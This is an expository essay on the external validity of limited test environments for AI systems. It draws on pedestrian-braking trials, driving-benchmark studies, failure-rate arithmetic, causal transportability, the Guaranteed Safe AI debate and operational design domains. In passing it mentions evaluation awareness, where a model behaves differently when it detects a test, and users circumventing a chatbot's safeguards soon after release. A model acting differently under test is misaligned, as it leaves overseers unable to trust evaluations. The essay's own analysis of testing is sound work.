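# When tests in a limited environment are enough to validate an AI system

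## What a limited test environment leaves out

Validating an AI system means establishing that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Testers can try it in only a few of those conditions. They may have a closed track with one dummy pedestrian, a library of recorded drives, or a sandbox with made-up customers. Every validation therefore involves inferring from the test results how the system will behave elsewhere.

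However many tests developers run, they still have to infer how the system will behave in conditions they didn't test. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) gives three reasons why autonomous systems will meet conditions that nobody foresaw: developers control little of the environment, new objects and events keep appearing in it, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. The last reason would be enough on its own, since twenty features with two values each, such as rain or no rain and day or night, make 1,048,576 combinations.

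The *system under test* is the AI system whose behaviour the testers want to establish, together with the software and tools deployed with it. For a language-model agent, this includes the tools it can call, since the same model may behave differently with different tools. The *operating environment* is everything that can affect the deployed system or that the system can affect. Harel and colleagues define a system's external environment similarly. It is easy to forget the things the system affects, such as the people who step aside for a hospital delivery robot. The *test environment* is the part of the operating environment that a test reproduces, in reality or in simulation. A *scoped test* is one whose environment the testers have deliberately limited to the part they judge relevant.

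*External validity* is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. The idea comes from the social sciences, where researchers ask whether a causal relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and outcomes (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026). A small test environment can have high external validity if nothing it leaves out affects the result. For language-model agents, the record so far is poor. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated 19 studies of behaviours that could leave developers unable to predict or steer a model, and gave none of them a high mark for external validity. The ratings are the reviewers' judgements, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

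### Conditions, factors and couplings

Testers can limit the environment by never testing some condition, by holding some factor fixed, or by preventing the system's actions from changing anything outside the test. The first two overlap, since a programme in which rain is always off never tests rain. But in practice, fixed factors are easier to overlook. Most people could tell that a daytime programme leaves out night driving, while a setting that stays the same in every run looks like part of the equipment.

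One influential test left out night driving. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, began rating pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which brakes for a pedestrian when the driver does not, but it tested the systems only in daylight. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS later used nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes to compare crash rates for identical vehicles with and without the feature. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), vehicles with the feature had 32% lower odds of a pedestrian crash in daylight and 33% lower odds under artificial light, but the feature made no difference on unlit roads at night. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen on such roads at night, as IIHS noted in *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

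IIHS then built a night test. Of the first 23 vehicles tested, 19 had one of the top two ratings in daylight but only 11 had one at night, IIHS reported in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). The daylight ratings were valid for daylight, but it would have been a mistake to apply them to pedestrian braking in general. Systems have since improved. In AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), four recent cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night runs, while the cars in AAA's 2019 study avoided it in none. But IIHS and AAA both ran their night tests on dry pavement, so the results don't cover rainy nights.

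Tests of language models often leave out changes in people's language that come after the test set's last date. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) lists such changes among the known reasons the link between test and use can fail. Testers cannot include future language, but they could include longer tasks and a wider range of users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of studies that rely on short artificial tasks and convenient volunteers. Testers also have good reason to leave some conditions out, and Uuk and colleagues think that high external validity may be impossible for the most dangerous behaviours under responsible research practices.

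The standard IIHS test of pedestrian crash prevention keeps the dummy's clothes fixed, with a black shirt and blue trousers, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) varied the clothes and the street lighting for three 2023 cars approaching at 40 km/h (25 mph). With the dummy in black, the brightest street lighting and low beams on, the Mazda CX-5 slowed by 84% and the Honda CR-V by 39%. When the researchers added reflective strips to the dummy's limbs, like those road workers wear, neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed at all under any lighting. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every trial but one, whatever the dummy wore.

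Testing with only one outfit hid a serious weakness in two cars and almost nothing in the third. Whether it is safe to fix a factor depends on the system as much as on the factor, and testers can't know whether it is safe without varying the factor at least once. Three cars are a small sample, but AAA found similar variety in four others. At night, the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from improving avoidance to making the system lose the pedestrian completely, though by day the clothing did no harm.

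Tests of language-model agents commonly limit how much the model may write before the test stops. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis of cybersecurity evaluations in which scores rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and produces) up to 50 million, so each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same amount to the score. A test that stops at one million tokens can therefore make the system look weaker than it would be in the hands of an attacker who can pay for more.

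Published results often omit settings that the testers fixed. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as the token limit or prompt template, that a second team would need to reproduce the score. These omissions matter because scores can change with the prompt and evaluation settings, a sensitivity that *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* counts among the threats to external validity.

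A limited test environment can also leave out the effect of a model's actions on what happens next. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for driving models, gives a model a recorded moment from a real drive and scores its plan for the next four seconds. The model never receives a view that resulted from its own plan, and the traffic moves as it did in the recording regardless of that plan. Engineers call this open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the car goes where the model steers it, and the next view depends on where the car went.

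*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. When the models only planned turns from NAVSIM's recorded frames, 86–95% of their plans passed. When they drove through turns themselves, in three simulators that rebuild camera views from real recordings, they passed 9–68%, even though the scoring rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100% of the simulated turns, so the turns were drivable.

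At least some of the failures fairly clearly come from small errors that build up. A car that enters the junction a few degrees off its line sees a slightly different scene, plans from that, and may drift further. Inside junctions, one model's plans strayed more than a set distance from the human path on 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human driver's positions, and on 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself. Gao and colleagues also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error. This fixed 36 of the turns, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction fixed 3. A test on recorded frames cannot show this buildup, because the human driver had already corrected every error before the model saw the next frame.

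Removing an interaction from the test can also make a sound system fail. If the tested car brakes where the original driver did not, a car replayed from the recording will carry on and hit it from behind. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced an earlier driving benchmark, cites work in which such unresponsive traffic caused most of the interventions in simulation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop scores often penalise valid manoeuvres that differ from the human driver's.

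Open-loop scores may still put systems in roughly the right order. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) matched published results for eight driving methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and scores on a closed-loop benchmark. They found no significant correlation for an older open-loop measure, distance from the human path. But eight methods is a small sample, and the results of Gao and colleagues give some reason for caution. On one of their three simulators, the order of the four models by turn pass rate is the exact reverse of their order on the second version of NAVSIM, while on another the two orders mostly agree. This difference may be partly because models tended to do best on the simulator their developers had used.

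For language models, the equivalent of a recorded drive is a stored conversation. Suppose a human agent in the stored conversation told a customer to restart the router, and the customer replied "that worked". The assistant under test asks for an account number instead, but the next message it receives is still "that worked". A grader can score each of the assistant's replies, but the test doesn't show whether a real customer would have given the number, asked again or hung up. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out more generally that a user's later inputs may depend on the model's responses, and that the history of a conversation does not by itself identify the process that produces the next message.

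### What the testers want to claim

How much an omission matters depends on whether testers want to show that the system can do X, that it does X at a certain rate, or that its failure rate stays below a limit.

Seeing a system do something in one environment is enough to show that it can, provided that the result can be reproduced and that success there would count as success in deployment. Testers do not need to know how common that environment is. The same holds for showing that a system can fail, which is why a few runs with reflective strips were informative about two cars. But failure to find an ability is much weaker evidence, because "the system cannot do X" is a claim about every environment, including those with larger token budgets. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), from a security company's research lab, expresses this asymmetry as odds. If a test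 procedure yields a false positive with probability ε, a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by 1/ε, or by 100 when ε is 1%. When harmful outputs are rare, a clean result barely changes those odds.

A rate depends on the mix of conditions over which it is measured. To estimate a rate in deployment, a test must contain the same conditions in the same proportions, or the testers must know those proportions and reweight the results. They also need to count opportunities for an event as well as the events themselves. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, examine California's reports on how often self-driving test cars disengaged. Companies chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so a low rate could reflect a good system or easy roads. Lin and colleagues conclude that the tested domain (for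 a vehicle, its operational design domain, the declared conditions under which it is designed to work) is part of the claim. A test can still omit a condition that is rare enough, because leaving it out barely changes the average.

That tolerance disappears when the claim is a strict limit, because most failures may occur under a rare condition. Testers must include that condition or have another reason to believe it is harmless, and they need many trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with at most a 5% chance of being wrong, testers need 299 trials without a failure, a figure Kaur also gives. By the same formula, they need 2,995 trials for a rate of one in a thousand and about 300,000 for one in a hundred thousand. For severe road crashes, Lin and colleagues cite a requirement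 of hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in safety.

Kaur's paper partly defends clean results, and the defence works for common failures. When the question is whether a harm rate is 1% or half that, 520 prompts without a harmful output are stronger evidence than 520 prompts with one. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble deployment. A million trials in dry daylight can put an upper bound on the failure rate in those conditions, but not in rain. Trials also don't help if the system can tell a test from real use (evaluation awareness) and behaves differently when it does.

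### An invented pedestrian detector

The following example and its figures are invented, because real systems do not allow exact arithmetic. A car uses a detector to spot pedestrians, and a miss occurs when a pedestrian is in view and the detector does not report one. Of the detector's encounters with pedestrians, 20% happen at night and 15% in rain, and rain is equally common in night and day encounters.

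| Condition | Share of use | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry daylight | 68% | 1% |
| Dry night | 17% | 3% |
| Rainy day | 12% | 2% |
| Rainy night | 3% | 20% |

Testers of a real detector would have only the results for the rows of this table that they had tested, and perhaps an estimate of the shares.

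## Conditions under which part of the environment is enough

Suppose the testers of this detector never tried it on rainy nights. The three conditions they did test make up 97% of its encounters with pedestrians, and the misses in them come to 0.68% + 0.51% + 0.24% = 1.43% of all encounters. Dividing by 0.97 gives the miss rate the testers would measure, about 1.47%. But they want the miss rate in use, which also depends on the misses on rainy nights.

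### Untested conditions

Let ε be the share of use that the tests leave out, r the failure rate in the tested part, and q the failure rate in the untested part, which the testers don't know. The overall rate R is the average of r and q, weighted by their shares:

R = (1 − ε)r + εq

Without evidence about q, we know only that it lies between 0 and 1. The overall rate R must therefore lie between (1 − ε)r, its value when q is 0, and (1 − ε)r + ε, its value when q is 1. For the detector, ε is 3% and the bounds are 1.43% and 4.43%. The true rate is 2.03%, nearer the lower bound because the detector still finds four in five pedestrians on rainy nights.

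The bounds stay exactly ε apart no matter how many more trials the testers run in conditions they have already covered. Whether that is close enough depends on the claim. A claim that the detector misses fewer than 5% of pedestrians would hold even if it missed every pedestrian on rainy nights, so the testers can leave those nights out. A claim of fewer than 3% requires the miss rate on rainy nights, q, to be below about 52%. A few dozen trials on rainy nights would probably be enough to check this, because they only have to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 52%. For a limit of one miss in a thousand, testers need separate evidence about any omitted condition that makes up more than 0.1% of use.

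The derivation assumes that the tested conditions occur in the same proportions in the tests as in use. Testers often spend extra time on hard conditions, which breaks this assumption. If 90% of the trials took place on dry nights and 5% in each of the other two conditions, the measured rate would be 2.85%, and the true rate would lie outside the resulting bounds of 2.76% and 5.76%. Weighting each condition's rate by its share in use avoids this error.

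Those shares also have to describe the users the upper bound is meant to cover. For someone who drives only at night, rainy nights make up 15% of encounters and the miss rate is 5.55%, which is above the upper bound for drivers as a whole. ε also has to include conditions that nobody listed. Harel and colleagues ask whether a valet-parking robot would detect a child forgotten in the car or a pet asleep under it. Testers who didn't think of these cases will probably leave them out of ε too, which makes their upper bound too low.

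### Fixed factors

Testers who tested only without rain would leave out 15% of use, and the formula would put the overall rate anywhere from 1.19% to 16.19%, which is too wide to be much help. To narrow the range, they need to know how the outcome depends on the factor they fixed.

The failure probability is P(fail | z, f), where f is the factor held fixed in testing and z is everything else that varies. The failure rate in use is the sum of P(fail | z, f) × P(z, f) over all combinations of z and f. If the failure probability for a given z is the same at every value of f, this simplifies to the sum of P(fail | z) × P(z) over all z. A test at any single value of f then gives the failure rate in use, provided that z has the same distribution in the test as in use. For example, the detector may miss more pedestrians at 11 p.m. than at noon, but only because it is darker. Testers can then run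 every trial at noon in a covered hall, as long as they reproduce the mix of light levels found in use.

Rain doesn't meet this condition, as the detector's miss rates show:

| Rain in the test | By day | At night | Added by night | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always off | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 1.4% |
| Always on | 2% | 20% | 18 points | 5.6% |
| As in use | 1.15% | 5.55% | 4.4 points | 2.03% |

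A team that tested only in dry weather would underestimate the overall rate by about a third. It would also conclude that darkness is a fairly minor problem, because the large effect of darkness appears only in rain. Testers can find such an interaction only by varying both factors.

Testers can also let the factor vary as it does in use. Combinations of factors, as well as each factor on its own, must then occur as often as they do in use. Suppose 20% of the trials take place at night and 15% in rain, as in real use, but the testers schedule all the rain during the day. Both factors have their correct shares, but the measured rate is 1.55% because the test never includes a rainy night.

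To support a claim about an upper limit, testers can instead fix the factor at its worst value. Keeping rain on gives a rate of 5.6%, which is a safe overestimate as long as rain never helps the detector. But the worst value can be hard to identify. In the braking trials by Kidd and Spivey, two of the three cars did worse with reflective strips than with black clothing, which a tester could reasonably have chosen as the hardest case.

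### Carrying results to a different setting

Testers often have results from one setting and want to make a claim about another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is possible. They call a result *transportable* if researchers can calculate it for the new setting from experiments in the old one and from observations, without repeating the experiment. They note that researchers usually list "threats" to external validity but seldom state the assumptions that would permit a transfer.

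Their first example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to apply in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, they can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here z is age, y is the outcome, do(x) means that the experimenter assigns the treatment, and the asterisk marks New York. The same calculation works for the detector. If it is moved to a city where 40% of encounters take place in rain, both by day and by night, the new miss rate is 0.6 × 1.4% + 0.4 × 5.6% = 3.08%. This requires measuring how often it rains in the new city, but not running a trial there.

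Pearl and Bareinboim show that applying this formula to every measured difference between two settings can give wrong answers. In their second example, z is language proficiency, which doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome but is correlated with age, which nobody measured. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers just learn the language younger, the result from Los Angeles applies to New York without adjustment. If the ages differ, the adjustment may be necessary.

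A detector test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the testers recorded wiper use instead of rain, and in the first city the wipers were on exactly when it was raining. The second city has the same amount of rain, but its cars have automatic wipers that also respond to harmless road spray, so the wipers are on in 30% of encounters. Reweighting by wiper use gives a miss rate of 2.66%, although the true rate is still 2.03%.

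The formula also fails when the treatment changes z. Pearl and Bareinboim's third example is a drug that works partly through a biological marker, such as cholesterol. Under their assumptions, the correct weights are the shares of each marker level among people who take the drug, not in the whole population. Similarly, a user's patience at the tenth message to a customer-service assistant depends partly on the assistant's first nine replies. Reweighting by how patient people are in general would be a mistake, because a different assistant would leave a different mix of patient and impatient users.

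To keep track of such cases, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and add a marker pointing to every variable whose causes may work differently in the two settings. Where there is no marker, they assume the mechanism is the same. They then use a set of algebraic rules, the do-calculus, to try to separate the terms that differ between the settings from the terms that need an experiment. If they succeed, observations in the new setting can supply the terms that differ. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a procedure that decides, for any such diagram, whether an experimental result can be transferred, and gives examples where it can't.

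Two environments can differ in how often the causes occur or in how those causes produce the outcome. Suppose pedestrians in the second city carry large umbrellas that hide their outlines. If the first city's tests included some umbrellas and recorded them, the testers can count umbrellas in the second city and reweight the test results. If no umbrellas appeared in the tests, the miss rate in rain is different in the second city, and weather data can't correct for that. The testers need trials with umbrellas, or enough records from the second city to estimate the rate there directly. A model that can tell a test from deployment poses the same problem, because "this is a test" is true in every ordinary test.

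Testers can't always tell from the data which case applies. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any data that fit the language-proficiency diagram also fit the age diagram, even though the two require different formulas. Testers have to choose between the diagrams using what they know about the causes.

### Cut couplings

Reweighting works when the test includes the relevant mechanisms but in the wrong proportions. Some test environments omit a mechanism, such as other drivers' reactions to the tested car. Engineers and social scientists have developed several ways to judge when such an omission is acceptable.

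Bernard Zeigler, in *Theory of Modelling and Simulation* (1976), used the term *experimental frame* for the conditions under which someone observes a system or its model, and the questions they want to answer. A frame specifies the inputs, the outputs to record, and the conditions that must hold for a run to count. A model is valid within a frame if, for those inputs, its outputs match the real system's closely enough. A replay of recorded traffic may therefore be valid for one question and invalid for another. Harel and colleagues want modelling languages that let engineers state how a simulation simplifies reality, for example by limiting the range of a variable or assuming a probability for some event.

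In the turn tests by Gao and colleagues, recorded drives were enough to judge single plans but not to predict whether a car would complete a turn. Each camera image depends on where the system has gone, so *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole environment as the test's input and uses a simulator to generate the sensor readings as the system moves.

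Herbert Simon and Albert Ando, in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), studied when it is safe to ignore real links between parts of a system. They considered *nearly decomposable* systems, which have strong links within each part and weak links between parts. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, the weak links matter, but each part depends on the others mostly through aggregates such as averages.

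Suppose two rooms share a wall, and each hour the warmer room loses, and the cooler room gains, 1% of the difference between their temperatures. If one starts at 20°C and the other at 10°C, the warmer room is at 19.9°C after an hour and about 15.7°C after a hundred hours. A model that ignores the cooler room would keep the warmer room at 20°C, so it would be wrong by 0.1°C after an hour and by about 4.3°C after a hundred. Testers can leave out a weak coupling like this if its accumulated effect stays within their tolerance for as long as the claim is meant to hold. A short test usually can't show this by itself, because the effect may be too small to measure before the test ends.

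Harel and colleagues describe a delivery vehicle in a factory yard that follows the same route so precisely that it wears out the floor or the grass. A single trip does almost nothing to the ground, so a test that resets the ground after every trip would never reveal the problem. People can also change gradually. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider an automated vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They note that the estimate of its failure rate might no longer hold if human drivers get used to such vehicles and become more aggressive around them.

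Computer scientists use *assume-guarantee reasoning* to prove things about large systems one part at a time. The proof for each part has the form "if the environment satisfies A, this part satisfies G". Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h starts to brake half a second after its detector reports a pedestrian. If the detector reports every pedestrian at least 25 metres ahead, and the coefficient of friction between tyres and road is at least 0.7, the car stops in about 21 metres and doesn't hit anyone who stays in place. Engineers can then prove separately that the detector reports pedestrians in time. If two parts each rely on the other, they also have to prove that neither can fail first, or the argument is circular.

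On packed snow, with a coefficient of 0.2, the same car needs about 56 metres. The proof is still correct, but it guarantees nothing there because its assumption is false. If the assumptions hold in all but a share ε of encounters, the failure rate is at most ε, which is the earlier bound with r equal to zero. A proof can therefore remove all doubt about the part of the environment it covers without reducing the uncertainty about the rest. Elimelech and colleagues similarly note that engineers have certified automatically generated controllers only relative to models that often simplify the real system. They also consider proofs about a neural network in isolation inadequate when the requirement concerns the whole loop of network, vehicle and surroundings.

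### Whether a safety proof needs a model of the whole world

Dalrymple and colleagues want to give advanced AI systems conditional guarantees of this kind. In their proposal, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. They think that tests alone can't give enough confidence in a dangerous system. They note that evaluators examined ChatGPT over several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

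Under the proposal, the world model must cover all future effects relevant to the specification. It doesn't have to describe everything the AI might affect, which would be impossible, or predict the relevant effects precisely. Where possible, it should overestimate what could happen. Nobody can model people accurately, so the world model can specify a set of possible behaviours for them, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. This is like testing the detector with rain always on, except that it covers every value of the factor, so nobody has to know which is worst.

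The set of pedestrian behaviors that a model allows may be too wide to be useful. If pedestrians can appear anywhere at any moment, a verifier can prove a car safe only if it doesn't move. If the model allows too few behaviors, the proof is easy but real pedestrians will violate its assumptions. A practical guarantee needs a set that contains what people really do and still leaves the car some safe actions.

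How much of the world must be modelled also depends on the specification. A rule that a drone must stay inside a fence requires a model of the drone, the wind and little else. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would, as the proposers acknowledge, require a very detailed world model, because whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. They suggest using rigorous models for engineered parts, such as sensors, and less rigorous ones for social interactions. That seems sensible, but a guarantee about harm to people would then depend on the less rigorous models.

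The proposers also address the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most δ, then a policy proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)<sup>n</sup>. If δ is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. So a small modelling error allows a useful guarantee over a short period but not over a long one, much as with Simon and Ando's weak links. The hard part is justifying the value of δ, which the formula doesn't help with.

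Their second reply is that an AI capable of reliably carrying out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI can carry out a plan with a model that is accurate only for the actions in that plan, while a verifier needs a model that is sound for every permitted action to prove that none causes harm. The AI's model might also exist only inside a neural network that nobody can audit. The proposers make a stronger point when they add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes its assumptions explicit.

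Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers would still have to convince others that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He also pointed to an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both co-wrote the 2024 paper, to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

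Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, replied to this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She distinguishes sound models, which imply only true things, from complete models, which imply everything true. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees may be sound without giving the temperature. Safety proofs need soundness but not completeness, so she thinks the critics ask for more knowledge than necessary.

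Ammann argues that scientists could show that a virus can't infect a human without simulating a human body. They could check each protein that the virus encodes against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. Because this check overestimates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. A narrow specification can thus reduce how much has to be modeled, but this one covers only infection, and a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin would need a different check. Ammann presents the virus check as beyond current capabilities.

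In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound overestimates are both feasible and narrow enough to prove anything useful. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct such an overestimate of human psychology, since Ammann had said the approach was meant to contain systems that might exploit it. Using a larger set of behaviours makes this hard, because a set that includes every way a person might respond to persuasion will include harmful responses.

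For DNA synthesis, Omohundro's answer was to change what the machine has to prove. A safety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it can't make any others. The world model would then have to describe the machine and possible attacks on it, but not human biology. This helps because engineers understand synthesis machines much better than they understand bodies. But the board must still decide, without a proof, which sequences are safe.

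The two sides also disagree about monitoring. Ammann proposes to monitor the deployed system and switch to a more cautious controller when observations depart from the model. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its engineers approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which worked well enough for the robot to beat most human players, according to Ammann. The approximation has no proven error limit, but a monitor could detect when the real ball behaves differently from the simulated one. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if there were a guarantee. However, monitoring is still useful when the guarantee is conditional, because a monitor can check whether the conditions still hold. It has to detect a violation early enough for the cautious controller to act, and it can't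 detect changes in anything it doesn't measure.

Ammann suggests that short guarantees may be enough. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the main controller will stay, over the next couple of steps, in a region from which a simpler backup controller can recover. The model then has to cover much less of the future. The backup controller still needs its own safety argument, and the design suits a power grid better than irreversible actions such as publishing dangerous information.

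Part of the dispute is about how much the proposers claimed. One critic thought they were promising failure rates of 0%, and Martinez Suñe replied that their safety specification may include probabilities of harm, so the aim is a bound on risk. Ammann also limits the approach to domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate. She names electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates and says the approach is unsuitable for making chatbots safe. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe such closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but appeal to the dangers of AI in general when arguing that it is important. On how much of the world to model, the two sides agree that a proof about a well-understood part is possible, but disagree about how many important dangers fall within such a part.

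Learned world models might extend that part. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse, and cites research in which the error from simplifying the environment is measurable. Measuring that error could give a value for δ, at least in situations like those measured. But Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety. Errors in memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions, and may persist when the model updates itself.

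The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice has since changed direction. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to build support for a rule that powerful AI should operate only through verified gatekeepers. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had dropped a competition for a dedicated machine-learning team because he expected many of the capabilities such a team would develop to arrive soon anyway. In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had moved £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Neither reason implies that adequate world models are impossible.

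The programme now begins with cybersecurity, where much of the relevant environment is software that engineers can inspect. In the programme's thesis, Ammann partly accepts Hatfield-Dodds's point about moving the problem. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

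## Declaring the operating conditions and how often they occur

Developers of automated vehicles write down many of these assumptions as an operational design domain (ODD). The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering association SAE International. It defines an ODD as the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function" (quoted in Ryan and McDermid, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*). An ODD can restrict operation to certain weather, places and times of day, and can require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent. For example, a robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city, at any hour, in any weather except snow.

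ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) sets out a common list of attributes for these declarations. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, including junctions, road surfaces and traffic lights. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, lighting and connectivity, which matters to vehicles that rely on remote help. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself. The developer states which conditions the ODD includes, which it excludes and which it allows only in some circumstances. The boundaries have to be objective, so "up to 5 mm of rain an hour" is better than "light rain".

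An ODD describes the system, while ISO uses the term *target operational domain* for the conditions in the place where the system will work. This domain is often larger than the ODD, and ISO accepts that no practical ODD will list everything that can occur there. According to *Investigating the Role of Simulation in the Approval Process of Automated Vehicles* (Hartmann, Bahn and colleagues, 2025), German authorities first approve the vehicle with its ODD, then approve a particular operating area after comparing the conditions there, including ones that might occur, with the ODD.

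Hartmann and colleagues want to do part of that comparison in simulation. Their example is a project to automate container lorries on two routes of about 3 km each in a Bremen freight village, where most of the other drivers are professionals. Their simulation would leave out any object that doesn't matter to the comparison. It is hard to know which objects matter, because this can depend on the system, as it did with the reflective strips.

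### When the system leaves its domain

A car may set off in dry weather and run into rain, which its developers excluded from the declared operating conditions. In its guidance, the University of York therefore expects developers to show that the vehicle drives safely within those conditions, notices when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. It can do this by handing control to a human driver or by reaching what J3016 calls a *minimal risk condition*. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes this as a condition that lowers the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't finish its trip. *Operational Design Domain*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a car that drives to a nearby roadside car park and waits for instructions.

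Excluding a condition from the ODD therefore improves safety only to the extent that the system detects that condition. Suppose the developers of the invented pedestrian detector exclude rainy nights. If the car always detects that it is raining at night and hands over control, the miss rate in automated driving falls from 2.03% to 1.47%. If it detects this only half the time, the rate falls to about 1.76%. If it never does, the rate stays at 2.03%.

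So testers also need some conditions from outside the ODD. ISO recommends testing scenarios inside the ODD, outside it and on its boundary, partly to check that the system switches on and off where it should. But ISO 34503 leaves the requirements for monitoring those conditions to others.

Ryan and McDermid, at the University of York, raise a more basic objection. An ODD is written in human terms, such as fog or road layout, but a neural network processes arrays of numbers and may fail under quite different conditions. In one of their examples, an image-recognition model labelled a mural on a building as a bus. Another is the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, even though almost any human description of road traffic would cover such a pedestrian.

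One proposal is to start with a human description of the operating conditions, then probe the trained model to find out which conditions it handles. Its proponents say they don't know how feasible this is. Until someone shows how to do it, an operational design domain (ODD) is best understood as a statement of where developers intend the system to work, which tests may contradict.

### Dividing the domain into classes

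An ODD with continuous quantities such as distance contains infinitely many situations. To get a finite list, engineers use an *ontology*, a formal description of the things that can occur in a domain, their properties and how they relate. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, builds one for automatic trains. It has four kinds of railway signal, and it divides a signal's distance along the track, distance to the side and height into four ranges each. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 classes, before counting whether the signal is red or green. The ontology describes a track as a list of segments, each with a range of lengths, a range of curvatures and a direction.

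Each class is an abstract test case. To run it, testers pick exact values at random from its ranges. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the classes until the system is likely to fail equally often throughout each one. For the pedestrian detector, "night" is too coarse because the miss rate is 3% on dry nights and 20% on rainy ones. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly apply the rule systematically with realistic resources. They would also need to know something about the failure rates before testing, so in practice they would probably divide the classes again after seeing the first results.

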